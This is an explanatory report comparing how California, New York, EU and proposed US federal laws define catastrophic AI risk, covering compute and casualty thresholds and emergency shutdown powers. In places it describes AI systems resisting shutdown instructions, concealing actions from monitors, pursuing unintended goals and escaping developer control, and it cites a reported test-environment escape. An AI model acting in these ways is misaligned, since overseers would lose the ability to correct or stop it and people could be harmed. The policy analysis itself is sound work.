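# Defining catastrophic AI risk in law: thresholds, research and defence exemptions, and who decides on a shutdown

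## What a legal definition of catastrophic AI risk has to do

As a legal term, "catastrophic AI risk" marks the point at which a law starts to treat an advanced AI system differently from ordinary software because of the harm it might do. California and New York use "catastrophic risk" in their statutes on frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Lawmakers usually identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for a related idea, and a 2024 California bill used "critical harm". In 2026, members of Congress proposed going further by using such terms to define when the federal government could order a company to restrict a model or switch it off.

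Officials have to be able to apply a legal definition of catastrophic risk quickly. Suppose a statute lets an official act against a model that poses such a risk, and a company's testers find that their newest model gives real help with making a pathogen. Nobody has died, but the official has to decide that day whether the model meets the definition and write down why. They may have to defend that decision in court a few weeks later.

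Even if the law doesn't define catastrophic AI risk, officials still have to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. The US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable, an Anthropic model, over a reported vulnerability. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI leaves open whether that was wise, but criticizes the fact that officials had to improvise with powers that weren't designed for frontier AI and that the company got no due process.

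### Guarding, reporting, intervening

A definition of catastrophic risk can do three separate jobs, and much of the confusion in this area comes from treating them as one.

A legal definition of catastrophic AI risk can specify what developers must guard against. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to mass casualties or enormous property damage by one of a few listed routes, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. A large developer must publish and follow a framework, meaning a written protocol for finding and reducing such risks. It must consider whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous and plan for that, even if no one has concluded that it is today.

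The definition can also determine what developers must report. California's law uses a separate term for this, "critical safety incident", which covers a short list of events. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a loss of control (the model acting against its developer's instructions, or escaping the developer's ability to stop it) that injures someone or destroys property. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it carries an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law sets no minimum number of victims for the 24-hour deadline.

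Finally, a legal definition has to specify when the state may intervene. SB 53 has no provision for this. The main American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that has not become law. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and a company that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million per violation per day.

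The law should not use the same wording for safety planning and for shutdowns, mostly because a good planning definition is broad. A developer that guards against a danger that never appears loses only money and some engineers' time. But frontier companies write safety protocols because they foresee serious risks from their models, so a "foreseeable and material" risk is arguably always present. An official who could stop a model on that finding alone could stop nearly all of them.

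Drafters seem to know this, since they add qualifying words as the legal consequences get heavier. SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, which is narrower than the risk itself. In the June 2024 version of SB 1047, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed, "critical harm" governed the developer's safety protocol and incident reports, but a court could order a full shutdown only in response to actual harm or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The FRONTIER Act adds the word "imminent", which it defines as "present or impending". That definition may not exclude much, because a foreseeable risk can be present long before any harm is near.

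The planning definition can also require too much. A company can plan by imagining an incident with a great many victims and working backwards from it. The Secretary would have to find that a particular model currently carries a risk of harm on that scale, in a single incident, by one of the listed routes, and would have to state the factual basis in writing. It isn't clear what evidence would show the likely size of an attack that hasn't happened, so a cautious official might wait for proof that only becomes available after people have been hurt.

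One solution is to make the trigger an event. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also only a bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. Covered incidents include a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, concealing its actions from a monitoring mechanism, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that causes deaths or economic damage above a set amount. The word "catastrophic" does not appear in the bill, although the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a measure for AI systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

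This wording is useful for intervention because investigators can look for such events in logs, and several of them could happen well before anyone gets hurt. Its weakness is that it is in the past tense, so it covers only events that have already happened. If testers discover that a model could help a novice make a weapon, but the model has done nothing outside the test, no covered incident has occurred and the Secretary has no emergency power. The wording would be even less adequate as a list of what to guard against.

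The threshold for reporting can be much lower, because a needless report does little harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies must report a loss of control even if it harms no one, and they must also report the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that an escape alone obliges the company to report, while the emergency power and the standard that auditors would apply both depend on catastrophic risk. This arrangement seems right, but officials could receive a steady stream of alarming reports and have no power to act on any of them.

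A definition can also reduce the government's power. According to its sponsor's summary, the emergency section of the FRONTIER Act would be the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If the definition were too narrow, the government would then have less power to act than it has now. Hashim (2026) similarly argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic has been circulating to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

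### The parts of a trigger

A shutdown trigger is the full set of conditions that must hold before an authority may order a model slowed, suspended or switched off. It has six parts, and the FRONTIER Act is a useful example because its text contains all six.

A legal definition of catastrophic AI risk first has to establish which models and companies the law covers, then how severe the harm must be, what kind of harm counts, and how the harm must be linked to the developer. The bill covers models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. The threshold for harm is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model provides weapons help that is not publicly available, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The developer's activity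 must also "materially contribute" to the result.

The fourth part covers likelihood and timing. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and either present or impending. The fifth part is the exemptions, which exclude information already public in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. The last part is the decision-maker, which in this bill is the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement.

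A case must meet all six of these conditions, so each one narrows what the definition covers. Suppose a model runs thousands of separate frauds, none of them large, that together cost people well over a billion dollars. The total losses are large enough, the conduct is theft and the model is covered, but the case probably fails because no single incident is big enough. Arguments about these bills tend to focus on the number of deaths, which is the easiest part to quote, but that number alone doesn't determine what a trigger would catch.

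### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule. The legislature decides in advance what speed is allowed, so a driver, a police officer and a judge can all tell from the car's speed whether the driver broke the law. A duty to drive at a speed that is safe for the conditions is a standard. It can penalise a driver doing 28 on black ice and excuse one doing 33 on an empty road, but nobody knows for certain what it required until someone with authority has judged the case.

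"More than 50 people" looks like a rule, while "serious and immediate danger" is a standard. Representative Sara Jacobs used the second phrase to describe the emergency authority in the planned SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Companies can plan around a number, including those that want to stay just under it. A standard can cover cases nobody foresaw, but it also gives officials more room to act on a grudge.

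The comparison with a speed limit fails before a disaster, because nobody can measure deaths that have not happened. People can apply "more than 50" afterwards by counting the deaths, but anyone applying it beforehand has to forecast the number and decide what "foreseeable", "material" and "impending" mean. A numerical threshold therefore gives much more certainty for a report filed after the fact than for an emergency order, where companies probably want certainty most. The Kill Switch Act's list of past events is closer to a workable rule, although people could still disagree about what counts as "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer".

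### The laws and proposals, and where they stand

Shutdown powers dropped out of American frontier AI legislation in 2024 and returned in 2026. In 2023 OpenAI was openly advocating licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The next year the California Senate voted 32 to 1 for SB 1047, whose remedies included a court-ordered shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their use was. Many saw the veto as a way to protect OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation*. Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which imposes safety and reporting duties but includes no shutdown power. New York's legislature had passed a RAISE Act that would have required companies to avoid releasing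 models with unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), but the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December closely tracks California's law. In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. It would override some state laws, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, the same day as the Kill Switch Act and shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached the company Hugging Face. By September Senate negotiators had their own draft, which included a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would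 let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Date | Legal status | Jobs of its definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | 2024 | Not law; governor's veto | Guard, report; different wording for court-ordered shutdown |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Law | Guard, intervene; a separate term, "serious incident", for reports |
| SB 53 (California) | September 2025 | Law | Guard, report |
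| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | December 2025 | Law | Guard, report |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 2026 | Bill; revised version since | Guard, report, intervene |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | July 2026 | Bill | Report, intervene |
| Anthropic's draft bill | October 2026 | Leaked discussion draft | Intervene |
| California recommendations | November 2026 | Recommendations to lawmakers | Guard, intervene |
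| SAFE AI Act | November 2026 | Outline, then discussion draft | Guard, report, intervene |
| Amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | 2026 | Proposed amendment | Intervene |

Of the three laws in the table, only the EU's ties its definition of risk to a power to restrict or withdraw a model. New York's attorney general can ask a court for an injunction, but for a breach of the Act rather than a finding that a model is dangerous. At the federal level, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from August, has one enacted AI law, which concerns sexual images published without consent.

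The federal proposals are moving quickly. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the July text would have partly overridden stronger state laws, but that neither the revised version nor its two main rivals would. The rivals are the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* confirmed on 23 November that California's recommendations had not become law either.

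It is unclear whether Illinois's frontier AI bill, SB 315, has become law. The legislature passed it with duties similar to California's and an added requirement for independent audits. It was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum published *Frontier AI Goes Federal* in June 2026. The July summary from Trahan's office counts it among state "statutes", which suggests that the governor had signed, but a passing mention in a sponsor's summary is weak evidence.

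## Which models and companies the laws cover

A model below a law's coverage threshold can't trigger a shutdown under that law, however dangerous it is. In the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce may restrict a "frontier developer's" work on a "frontier model", and both terms depend on training compute. Suppose government testers show that a model built with half the required compute can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Even if the Secretary expected thousands of deaths within weeks, the bill would give the Secretary no power to restrict the model. The bill makes itself the only federal route to an emergency restriction, but only for frontier models, so officials would have to rely on export controls and any older powers they could interpret broadly enough to cover this one.

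### The tests side by side

California's SB 53 covers two groups of developers. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) is a frontier developer, who must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Most of the other duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which the law firm Latham & Watkins describes as those whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the figure at $100 million, and the California State Assembly analysis lists the increase among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. New York uses the same numbers but, as Gluck notes, covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

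The EU's threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page (AI Act text as of 27 July 2026), the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the systemic-risk class. A company can try to rebut this presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, but not by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its size, training data, inputs and outputs, and other criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. None of the American tests lets an official add an individual model that falls below the threshold. Classification in the EU now has consequences. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and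 fine their providers took effect on 2 August.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives its compute threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations, but the drafters presumably meant 10^26. Above that threshold, the bill classifies companies by their revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, which must also hire a licensed independent evaluator, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a laboratory with no revenue could spend $10 billion and have no duty to write a safety framework. The emergency power applies to any frontier developer, whatever its revenue or spending. That seems right, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its sales.

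The AI Kill Switch Act covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. To be covered, a company must operate the technology, offer it to others, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* reads the Act as broader than the state laws in one respect, because it includes companies that build systems on top of someone else's model. However, the lawyer expects few companies to meet the revenue test.

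If "such technology" in the U.S. House of Representatives text means an individual model, that revenue test exempts a new model until the year after it earns half a billion dollars. This period includes the months when people know least about the model. The drafters probably meant all the covered technology a company sells, but the text is unclear. A model that a company keeps for its own use may also fall outside the law, since the company isn't offering it to anyone.

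| Instrument | Status | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Law | Over 10^26 operations | None for basic duties; over $500 million annual revenue for most others |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Law | Over 10^26 operations, with a link to New York | As in California |
| EU AI Act | Law | Over 10^25 operations (presumption), or designation | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Over 10^26 operations | None for emergency orders; two tiers for other duties |
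| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Over $100 million of computing | At least $500 million revenue from the technology |

### Estimating training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers a rough formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The formula uses 6 because each parameter is involved in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training program works backwards to adjust that parameter. The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Many large models activate only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those models the number of active parameters gives a better estimate.

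Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

This is about seven times the EU's threshold and 28% below the American one. In California, the company would not be a frontier developer unless it had another model above the threshold. If it then uses another 4 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers, the total rises to 1.12 × 10^26. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all count later training, so the model becomes a frontier model under all three.

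When a model is near a threshold, the way its computing is counted can determine which side it falls on. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, which would be enough to move this model back below 10^26. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers count the computing they use to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples, but not the computing they use for failed experiments or safety testing.

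Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The extra training in the example would qualify, at 56%. Most fine-tuning would not, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to regulate AI through its chips, puts the typical amount below 1% of the original training compute. Someone could remove a model's refusals with far less than a third. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, used a fixed threshold instead. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

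The Kill Switch Act's test also depends on the price of computing. Suppose a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second rents for $2 an hour. The 7.2 × 10^25 operations would take 50 million chip-hours and cost $100 million, exactly the threshold. At $3 an hour the bill covers the model, and at $1.50 it doesn't. SB 1047 used the price at the start of training, but the Kill Switch Act names no date, so a model might cease to be covered just because cloud prices fell. The bill also refers to computing used to "develop" a system, which could include experiments. That reading would cover considerably more computing, because Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most research computing is used for work other than final training runs.

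### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before the model exists, because it has to reserve the chips and plan the training run. The EU requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the compute threshold. An agency with emergency powers can then work out in advance which companies to watch. Capability tests can't identify these companies as early, because they require a model to test. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but considers it impractical to write a precise list of capabilities and tasks.

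A high compute threshold also exempts small companies. Supporters of SB 53 told the California Legislature that it would apply only to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. But small companies will stay exempt only if the threshold remains above the compute they use. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 became the first model to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

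Outsiders have trouble checking which models and companies the laws cover, because compute is easy to measure mainly for the company doing the training. The think tank Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. It also wrote that no current model met the threshold, but Epoch's estimate for Grok-3 contradicts that. A regulator that relied on public information could make the same mistake.

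### What a compute threshold misses

The biggest problem is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would fall below the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 in a little over two years. At the fastest, the same drop would take about seven months. The range is too wide to show when a legislature should revise its threshold, but even the slowest rate would quickly make a fixed one obsolete. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

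Recent models from the Chinese company DeepSeek are an example of this. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion for each token. By the formula above, it would need about 34 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold and 340 trillion to reach the American one. Three months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported a base model that roughly matches that model while activating at most 16 billion parameters, so each training token takes about a third as much computing. The total saving could be smaller if the new model trained on more tokens.

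Distillation gets around the threshold more directly. A developer has a large model produce answers, often with the reasoning written out, and trains a smaller model on them. According to Counterpoint Research, DeepSeek used its R1 model to train six smaller models this way, and they gained much of its reasoning ability. The American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the later training of its own model. The EU guidelines leave the large model's training compute out of the smaller model's total. The smaller model could therefore be nearly as capable as a covered model but legally count as small, although the Commission could still designate it.

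A model can also improve after training, sometimes greatly, if it has more computing power to reason with when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares existing thresholds, found that all of them depend on training compute and none imposes duties based on run-time computing. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) says run-time computing helped OpenAI solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. None of that computing would count towards a threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that regulators should include run-time computing because developers can trade one kind of computing for the other. But the amount used at run time depends on the user. The same model might answer one person in a second and work for a week for another, so a law that counted run-time computing would have to cover particular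 uses of a model or guess at the heaviest use anyone might pay for.

These objections are strongest against using compute as a permanent test of danger. Compute still works fairly well for finding the first model with a new ability, because the companies that get there first tend to spend the most on compute. It works less well for the models that follow. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If those open-weight models stay under the 10^26 threshold, an American emergency power would cover a new dangerous ability for about four months before an uncovered model had it too.

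### Small, foreign and open-weight developers

Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 as an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that, on the company's own list of 35 benchmarks, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked the model third, behind those two. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

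K3's size alone doesn't determine whether the American tests cover it. If it activates about 3% of its parameters, the same share as the largest DeepSeek-V4, and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its training took an estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The EU would then presume systemic risk, but the model would be far below the American threshold of 10^26. A low figure would not be surprising, since Chinese laboratories have much less computing power. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing last year as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

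Suppose instead that a small company trains an equally capable open-weight model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and earns $40 million a year. The EU's duties apply in full. In California the company has to publish a report with the model and report incidents. It doesn't need a safety framework unless a larger company controls it, in which case the affiliate rule in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) adds the parent's revenue to its own. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power also applies, but the Kill Switch Act doesn't, even if the model has already sabotaged an instruction to shut down. Open-weight developers may stay under that bill's revenue threshold for a long time, because other companies can host the model and collect the fees. A host that earned $500 million from the model could itself be covered.

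The main difficulty with foreign developers is enforcement. The EU's rules apply wherever a company is based, and uploading weights to a public repository for download in the EU counts as putting the model on the market. The FRONTIER Act covers companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which seems to include a Chinese laboratory with American customers. But a laboratory with no staff or assets in the United States could ignore a $10 million daily penalty.

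Publishing a model's weights limits what an order can achieve, even if the developer obeys it. The developer can close its own service and stop distributing copies, but it can't recall the ones people already have. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by extending an order to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. That might include a cloud company that hosts the model under a contract with the developer, but probably not one that simply downloaded the weights, which may serve a large share of the users. An analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* expected major platforms such as Databricks to offer Kimi K3 once its weights were released.

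Officials could at least find a large host and ask it to stop. Private copies are harder to trace, and running one doesn't take a data centre. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running a public 284-billion-parameter model on a single server with four accelerator cards. The model produced about 1,000 tokens a second while handling 32 requests at once. To stop a dangerous model like that, officials would have to issue the order before the developer published the weights.

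## How many deaths and how much damage count as catastrophic

Most American lawmakers have settled on defining catastrophic harm as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These figures appear in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the FRONTIER Act and, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. The table also includes two versions that lawmakers later replaced.

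| Text | Status | People | Money | Can harms from several incidents count together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (June 2024 version) | Vetoed | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million | Yes, for related cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
| SB 53 (July 2025 version) | Replaced | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes, within one scheme or course of conduct |
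| SB 53 (final figures) | Law | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, property only | No |
| RAISE Act (as passed in June 2025) | Replaced | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | No rule against it |
| RAISE Act (as amended) | Law, effective January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Bill | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | No |
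| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | At least 10 killed | At least $100 million, "economic damages" | No rule against it |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked draft | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | No |

The June 2024 version of SB 1047 used "mass casualties" without a number, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). It also covered other grave harms "of comparable severity". A judge would have had to decide whether, say, eight deaths were enough. Federal law on the investigation of violent crime defines a "mass killing" as three or more killings in a single incident, but a company would surely have argued that "mass casualties" in a law about catastrophes meant more deaths than that.

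### How 100 became 50

In July 2025 SB 53 still had a threshold of more than 100 people. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the financial threshold was more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property", and the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By 5 September the bill had lowered the number of people to 50, limited the financial threshold to property damage, and dropped the words "scheme, or course of conduct".

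It isn't clear why the death threshold fell. The committee's September analysis of *SB 53* (2025) lists thirteen ways amendments had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The lower threshold isn't on the list, presumably because it widens the definition. The new wording on incidents narrows it. A single attack that kills 60 people meets only the September definition, while ten linked attacks that each kill 12 people meet only the July definition. The two changes look like a bargain, but they could be unrelated.

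New York lowered its casualty threshold when it adopted California's wording. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) quotes the amended definition, which uses 50 people and $1 billion.

Both states lowered the casualty figure while reducing the law's penalties. California cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York cut its maximum for a first violation by the same amount, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Neither state uses the casualty figure to decide when to stop a model, so lowering it probably added little to developers' burden.

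### Injuries, lost business and share prices

People often shorten the threshold to "50 deaths", as the California committee did in its synopsis. That makes it sound higher than it is, because serious injuries count too. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) makes it sound too low by describing the test as "killing or injuring" more than 50 people, which would include minor injuries.

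The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "serious injury", and the choice of definition could decide a case. In California's law on battery, a concussion or a broken bone can be a serious bodily injury. The main federal criminal definition requires a more severe injury, such as one involving a substantial risk of death, extreme pain or a lasting loss of function. Suppose a model's cyberattack makes two commuter trains collide, killing three people and leaving 55 with concussions or broken bones. Under the Californian definition, there are 58 casualties and the incident is catastrophic. Under the federal definition, there might be only a dozen casualties. Neither definition applies automatically to an AI law, so officials would have to choose one and justify their choice.

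The casualty test in the Kill Switch Act counts only deaths. An incident that killed nine people and maimed 500 would not meet it. It might still qualify under the money test, because "economic damages" in an American injury case usually include medical bills and lost earnings. If those averaged $200,000 for each injured person, the total would be exactly the $100 million threshold. But the U.S. House text doesn't define the term, so this is a guess about how a court would read it.

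The difference between property damage and economic damage matters most for cyberattacks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and businesses lost billions of dollars, but the update destroyed very little property. If an escaped AI model caused the same disruption, the Kill Switch Act would probably count the lost business, but the FRONTIER Act might not. Its definition of property includes "intangible property", which should cover stolen bank balances and perhaps deleted data, but less clearly covers a week of lost ticket sales.

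SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude losses in the value of shares. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has a separate section headed "Loss of equity". The exclusion seems sensible because a company's market value can fall by far more than $1 billion without anything being broken. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on one day in January 2025, after a cheap and capable model from DeepSeek alarmed investors. Counting share losses would also count some damage twice, because a company's share price falls partly in anticipation of its repair bills.

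The Kill Switch Act has no such exclusion. If a court treated lost share value as economic damage, a 1% fall in the shares of a $10 billion company would meet the $100 million test. The drafters probably didn't intend that, and adding a sentence to the bill would rule it out.

### Ten incidents with 20 deaths each

Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and disrupts ten hospitals over two weeks, and 20 people die at each. The 200 deaths are about four times the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but no hospital has more than 50 casualties. The bill requires the harm to arise from "a single incident" but doesn't define the phrase, so it's unclear whether the deaths would be counted together.

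The company would say that there were ten incidents. In California, it could add that legislators removed "scheme, or course of conduct" from the bill, and courts often assume that a deletion was deliberate. The government could reply that the escape was the incident, because the definition refers to an incident "involving a frontier model" evading control. All 200 deaths would then have arisen from one event. This argument is reasonable, but it wouldn't work if ten unrelated criminals had each used the same model to attack a hospital.

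This problem often arises in insurance law. After the September 11 attacks, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers spent years in court over whether two planes hitting two towers were one "occurrence" or two. Juries reached different answers for different insurers because the wording of the policies differed. The parties could wait for a ruling because the disputes were about money, but an official deciding whether to suspend an AI model could not.

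The other texts handle the hospital attacks better. The July version of SB 53 would have covered them as one course of conduct. SB 1047 expressly included mass casualties from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that occurred "over multiple related incidents". Under the Kill Switch Act, each attack would meet the ten-death test by itself, and the Secretary of Homeland Security wouldn't need to count deaths because the escape would already be a covered incident.

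The single-incident rule is a little less strict for a shutdown than it appears, because the FRONTIER Act's shutdown test concerns future harm. After the fifth hospital attack, the Secretary of Commerce wouldn't have to add up the deaths so far, but could find a foreseeable risk that a later attack would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. However, five attacks that killed 20 people each would be fairly good evidence that the sixth would kill about 20, which would make that finding harder to justify.

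Harm that builds up slowly is harder to cover. Suppose the escaped model instead alters medication records around the country, causing two deaths a week, or 52 after 26 weeks and 104 after a year. The deaths would occur at different hospitals, and doctors might not connect them for months. The government could still argue that all the deaths arose from the escape, but a judge might find it odd to call a year of separate poisonings a single incident.

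A legislature could fix this by adding together all harm with a common cause over, say, 12 months. It would need to define "common cause" carefully, because a model with hundreds of millions of users could contribute to 51 unrelated serious injuries in a year without being unusually dangerous. The phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" was a fairly good compromise, since it required some connection between the harms but allowed them to happen at different times.

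### Weighing lives against money

American agencies already put a money value on preventing deaths when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's "value of a statistical life" was $13.7 million in 2024 prices. The figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of a particular person's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. Later adjustments for inflation and incomes should change the calculations below only slightly.

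This value lets us compare the two halves of each threshold. The table treats every casualty as a death and ignores the difference between "at least" and "more than".

| Text | Casualty threshold | Value at $13.7 million per death | Money threshold | Money threshold per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft | 50 | $685 million | $1 billion | $20 million |
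| AI Kill Switch Act | 10 | $137 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| July 2025 SB 53, original RAISE Act | 100 | $1.37 billion | $1 billion | $10 million |

The FRONTIER Act gives lives more weight relative to money than the Department of Transportation does. At the department's value, 50 deaths are equivalent to $685 million, but the Act requires property damage to exceed $1 billion. The Kill Switch Act gives lives less weight than the department does, because its $100 million is equivalent to only about seven deaths. SB 1047's $500 million would have been equivalent to about 36. In California, the cut from 100 casualties to 50 doubled the weight on lives, because the money figure stayed the same. The drafters probably chose round numbers without working out these ratios.

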